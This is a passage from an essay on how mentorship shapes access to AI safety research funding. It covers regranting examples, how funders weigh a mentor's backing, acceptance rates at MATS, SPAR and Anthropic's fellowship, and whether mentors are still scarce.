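Manifund has the least formal process. Anyone can post a public proposal on its website, and regrantors, who each have a budget and wide discretion over how to spend it, can fund it. Manifund encourages regrantors to ask friends and colleagues for leads. A mentor is therefore formally optional, but one who knows a regrantor could be very useful.

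### When the mentor is also the funder

Sometimes the regrantor and the mentor are the same person. In 2023 Hubinger became the main funder of a project by Jesse Hoogland, whom he had mentored in MATS. Hoogland's team wanted to find out whether sudden changes during a neural network's training could help explain how its internal structure develops. Hubinger and three other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, together gave $143,200.

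Richardson (2025) calls this the "sweet spot for regranting" in *What makes a good "regrant"?*. Donors may know that Hubinger is an expert, but only someone who has worked with Hoogland knows what he is like as a researcher. An LTFF manager would have to get that information from a mentor and decide how far to trust it. Hubinger already had it and could act on it directly. At the LTFF, by contrast, he had stayed out of the vote on Shimi.

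The grant seems to have worked out well. Hoogland said it let the team start months earlier and let other funders see who had backed them. The team founded a research organisation, Timaeus, which published several papers and received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found that money anyway. He works for Manifund and chose this grant as one of its successes, so we can't tell from this grant how regrants to former mentees usually turn out.

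The number of backers may also make the case look stronger than it was. According to Manifund, Weinberg and Kidd added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement, so the four contributions were not all independent judgements. Kidd also helped run MATS, where Hubinger had mentored Hoogland.

Richardson is more wary of regrantors who fund projects they are involved in. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who gave $250,000 to a publishing platform run by the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks was executive director. Richardson thought the project was promising, but he said donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could have given to the centre directly. Hendrycks objected to the grant being listed among the weaker examples, partly because the platform had launched only weeks before. A regrantor who paid a current mentee to work on the regrantor's own research agenda would raise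 a similar concern, because the regrantor would be judging the project, choosing the researcher and benefiting from the work.

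## Applicants who know nobody in the field

A funder who prefers applicants with a mentor also favors people who can find one. Experienced researchers have little time to spare, and newcomers often meet them through a university, a shared office or a friend. An equally able person who lives far from the field's main cities may never get the chance to ask. The preference then rewards applicants for where they live, where they studied and whom they know. Each grant also adds to the recipient's track record, which makes the next grant easier to get.

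Adam Shimi, who had a weekly hour with Evan Hubinger when the LTFF supported him, said in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* that funding was hard to get without personal recommendations. He proposed a European centre that could help evaluate people outside the field's American and British social circle. Moving to the San Francisco Bay Area or Britain instead often requires a visa. Shimi was talking about recommendations in general, but the problem is probably worse for mentors, because they are harder to get than recommendations.

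In the same interviews, JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, which advised newcomers, said that some people are capable but impossible to assess. Nobody can put years of reading an alignment forum on an application, and degrees, the usual proof of ability, take a long time to get. Missing one prestigious place also makes the next harder to win, even for someone who came 53rd for 50 places. Hepburn had talked to people who applied for a role he advertised, including those he rejected, and learned that application forms can leave out a lot. An applicant might write that they belonged to a group they had actually founded, a mistake that someone who knew them would not have made.

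People in the field have described the same dependence on contacts. *AI safety undervalues founders*, written by someone who helped MATS grow, says the necessary connections came from a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. It adds that grantmakers often visit a few shared offices, such as Constellation and LISA, that many potential founders cannot enter.

### What a missing mentor tells a funder

In the invented example of 100 applicants, a mentor's backing raised the estimated chance of success from 20% to 50%. Experts took on 16 people, 8 of whom would succeed. The other 84 had no mentor, and 12 of them would succeed, or about 14%. Having no mentor is therefore mild evidence against an applicant who could have asked an expert.

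If we add 100 equally good applicants who cannot reach any expert, none of them will have a mentor, however good the project. Lacking one therefore isn't evidence about their projects, and their chance of success stays at 20%. A manager who can't tell the two groups apart sees 184 people without mentors, 32 of whom would succeed, and puts everyone's chance at 17%. That is too low for the applicants who couldn't reach an expert and too high for those whom experts turned down.

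Even so, a manager with money for only 16 grants would do best to fund the 16 mentored applicants. Eight of them would succeed, compared with about three of 16 outsiders chosen at random. This preference can be sensible for the funder and still be unfair to outsiders. It passes over 20 outsiders with good projects, so the funder has reason to look for other evidence about them, such as a call or a sample of their work.

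Applicants can help by explaining why they have no mentor. "I wrote to four researchers, and the two who replied had no time" suggests that nobody declined because they thought the project was weak. A manager can't easily check the explanation, but it takes only a sentence to write.

### Does seeking approval breed conformity?

In the online discussion about mentoring rejected applicants, the commenter who argued with Asya Bergal also feared that the fund would encourage herd behaviour and filter out people with unusual ideas. The commenter thought its managers were funding work they expected others to consider good, after only a quick assessment. Academic reviewers have rejected research that later won Nobel Prizes, even though they have finished papers, more time and more senior colleagues. The commenter was criticising the managers' judgement, but relying on an established mentor's approval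 adds another person who may dislike an unfamiliar idea.

Bergal replied that poor work can harm a young field, because able people see it, decide that the researchers are amateurs and stay away. Bergal gave the example of cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which never won scientific respect. Bergal doubted that most weak grants would do that much damage, but thought they would affect who became interested in the field. The commenter expected people to forget bad work.

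Bergal also said that the LTFF had deliberately chosen managers with different views and gave a lot of weight to a single manager's strong enthusiasm. It had made many grants that at least one manager would not have funded. This helps applicants when the managers disagree, but not when an idea looks odd to all of them. If the available mentors share the managers' outlook, they may have turned the idea down already.

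Hubinger's idea of "a sort of tenure" protects unusual work only when it comes from people who have proved themselves. He wrote that he would have supported John Wentworth even if he hadn't found Wentworth's current project exciting. A newcomer can get this protection by joining such a researcher, as David Reber did with Michael Cohen, but then the unusual idea is usually the senior researcher's.

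Mentors do tend to prefer their own ideas. One of AI Safety Camp's organisers said in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* that participants used to devise projects and then ask for mentors, who often weren't very interested and were hard to bring back. For the next camp, the organisers asked mentors to propose the projects. Shimi, who coordinated the mentors, thought they knew better which projects were useful. The change may well have prevented some bad projects but also reduced variety.

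A commenter on the interviews pointed out that newcomers who are told what to do may never find a new approach, but that most people who try to think for themselves produce unsurprising ideas. The commenter suggested deeper criticism, such as asking for the most fundamental reason a proposal must fail. A mentor can offer this criticism without choosing the newcomer's research question. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that students did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors. A funder worried about conformity could ask who chose the question and what the mentor disagrees with.

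### Grants to people without a senior mentor

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom its managers barely knew, a $2,491 grant partly because of his topic, the evolution of altruism. Hubinger valued the topic because evolution is the only known case of a simpler process producing minds as capable as ours, and because understanding altruism could help with aligning several AI systems that interact. In the fund's May 2021 report, he called the grant "somewhat speculative" and said its small size had lowered the standard it had to meet, though this was not a large factor.

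Carauleanu was not a complete outsider, however. Hubinger talked to him before deciding and already had some experience with his collaborator, Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea. That connection gave Hubinger some basis for his decision, although Cirstea wasn't a senior mentor vouching for a junior applicant.

Carauleanu later worked on self-other overlap, a method of training a model to represent itself and others more similarly so that it deceives people less. This work is clearly connected to altruism, but $2,491 pays for very little research, and he might have taken the same path without the money.

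Wentworth relied on his published work. The fund gave him $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will tend to learn many of the same concepts people use. Hubinger had read many of Wentworth's posts and named one as his favourite. He also noted that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were very positive about the work. Wentworth did not need a mentor, but he still benefited from the approval his posts had earned from people the managers trusted.

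Publishing before applying takes time that not everyone has. An anonymous interviewee in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* said Wentworth had worked in finance and so did not need to justify his projects to others. Someone who needs a grant to pay the rent can't easily spend a year building a body of work first.

Managers could also get to know an applicant with no mutual acquaintances through a call, which takes little time. Bergal didn't know Toby Bonvoisin, who wanted $18,000 for the first part of a doctorate at Oxford on how viruses spread in hospitals. They had a call about his motivations and plans, and his thoughtful answers persuaded Bergal that he would probably go on to do work that mattered to the fund. He had also passed one demanding selection, since Oxford had already offered him a place.

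These three people all received grants, so their cases can't show how often the fund turned strangers away.

### Mentorship programmes

Applicants can find a mentor by applying to a programme such as MATS or SPAR, without a personal introduction. MATS's *Autumn 2026* invites people of all backgrounds, does not require experience in AI safety, and promises at least an hour a week with a mentor. MATS staff also help fellows with grant applications. In SPAR's spring 2026 round, mentors offered more than 130 projects, and many earlier SPAR participants had started with no research experience.

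The table gives recent acceptance rates. The MATS figures come from *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS's unsigned analysis of its selection data. SPAR's autumn 2025 figures come from its *Advice for applying*, and its 2026 figures come from its operator, Kairos (2026). *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* reports the figures for Anthropic's fellowship.

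| Programme | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | not given | not given | 13% to 33% |
| SPAR, 2026 | 6,000 | over 500 expected | about 8% or more |
| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2025 | over 2,000 | 32 | at most 1.6% |

SPAR's acceptance rate in autumn 2025 was 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. The extra applications may not explain the whole difference, because people who apply to more projects may also be more determined or better qualified. Choosing a less popular project probably helps too, since one received 249 applications and another only five.

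The 2026 rate is a rough minimum, because Kairos expected to accept "well over 500" people and some applicants may have sent more than one of the 6,000 applications. There had been 2,400 applications six months earlier, but many of the new ones were weaker, so a strong applicant's chances have probably fallen by less than the totals suggest.

MATS removed 1,399 of its summer applicants before any mentor reviewed them. Language models graded their materials, which made personal connections matter less at that stage. But the scoring for experimental research favoured people already close to the field, reducing an applicant's research score by 15% for experience in an adjacent area and by 40% for experience in a distant one.

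Applying also takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application and not getting an offer. Applicants can reuse some of that work because other programmes ask similar questions. MATS says that it often accepts people who have applied several times and that a past rejection doesn't count against them.

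### Do programmes widen access?

For people outside the main hubs, practical help may matter as much as the mentor. MATS pays a stipend, provides housing and can arrange US visas, and about half its fellows are international, according to its announcement for summer 2026. SPAR requires no visa and leaves time for a job, but *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists it as unpaid.

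The *Roadmap* also suggests that the bottleneck has partly moved to an earlier stage, before paid fellowships. It recommends doing short courses and unpaid fellowships before trying paid, full-time fellowships. It estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median person accepted to a paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or an equivalent achievement. Beginners often need a mentor to write such a paper, so less selective programmes like SPAR are especially important to someone with no contacts.

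Contacts may still help in the application process. MATS asks for two references, and its *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares applicants by who their referees were. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation among the people they wanted to work with, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Part of the gap arises because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no recorded reference, many of whom had dropped out early. Without them, the 7.2% rises to 8.9%.

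This remaining gap doesn't prove favouritism, because people who have worked at an AI safety organisation can name a referee there and may also be better prepared. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compared mentors' evaluations of 86 fellows in an earlier cohort. Fellows with such a referee averaged 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. Among the 59 fellows with scores from central reviewers, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve predictions based on those scores.

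That result is weak evidence against relying on referees, because it covers only people MATS had accepted. Applicants without contacts may have needed to be unusually good to get in, which would hide a difference in the wider pool of applicants. The analysis of references nevertheless recommends showing mentors more prominently whether an applicant has a referee in the field, describing this as a low-effort way to tell that the person is already part of it. That could further disadvantage applicants without contacts, which matters for a programme that hopes to find overlooked people.

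### Finding a mentor directly

Applicants can also write to researchers without going through a programme. *Stop applying and get to work* recommends choosing a risk, finding out who is working on it, and offering to solve a problem they have. The advice comes from one person, who spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships before starting to contact people with specific offers of help. Most cold emails will probably go unanswered.

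In a good first message, the applicant asks for little and makes their ability easy to judge. For example, they might write, "I repeated the second experiment in your paper on a smaller model and found a weaker effect. I can test three more models this month. Would you spend half an hour looking at the results?" If the work is useful, the applicant can propose a longer project and ask for an hour a week. By then the researcher will have seen some of their work, so the agreement will also be stronger evidence for a funder.

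This approach is also harder for some applicants than for others. *Stop applying and get to work* is written for people with enough savings and suggests offering help for free. Its writer had support from the EA Hotel, which provides free or cheap food and accommodation to people working on such problems. Someone with a full-time job and a family may manage one small experiment but not months of unpaid work.

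Public courses are another way to meet mentors. Hubinger recruited 14 people from an introductory AI safety course and gave each half an hour a week while they studied. He then kept half of them for a research project and gave each an hour a week. Each stage took him seven hours a week, while another organisation handled the interviews and logistics. Hepburn also introduced newcomers to possible mentors, because many people are too afraid of rejection to contact mentors themselves.

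Applicants can also ask for a small grant first, which would give fund managers some work to inspect before a larger request. The LTFF could have made 14 grants the size of Carauleanu's with the money it gave Wentworth. Small grants are now harder to get because the Transformative AI Fund and BlueDot usually make larger ones, so a public proposal on Manifund may be a better choice.

### Are mentors still scarce?

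In 2021 Adam Gleave thought mentorship might soon stop being a major bottleneck. More senior safety researchers were graduating, and many wanted faculty jobs. He had the impression, "by no means rigorous", that the number of PhD candidates was growing more slowly. He hoped new academic labs would attract people with no connection to effective altruism, though he expected the quality of PhD applicants to drop outside the top 20 or so universities.

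Gleave was right that more people would be willing to mentor. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS heard from 87 prospective mentors who wanted a total of 223 fellows, but it expected to accept only 80. Some of those researchers might have taken on someone with an independent grant, though others may have wanted a fellow only because MATS would select, pay and support that person.

But the number of people seeking mentors kept growing. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year to increase its capacity.

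However, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. This shortage can coexist with a surplus of people volunteering to mentor, because meeting a fellow once a week for three months is easier than managing an employee for years, and not everyone willing to mentor has the experience to do it well.

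The interviews also suggest that contacts still matter after a first project. Employers gave most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They found ordinary academic references much less useful because "every professor says their students are brilliant". For an applicant who knows nobody, a mentor's detailed assessment may therefore be as valuable as the research itself.

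Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support newer or less experienced mentors. If this works, programmes could draw on more of the people willing to mentor, and newcomers would depend less on the few well-known researchers.
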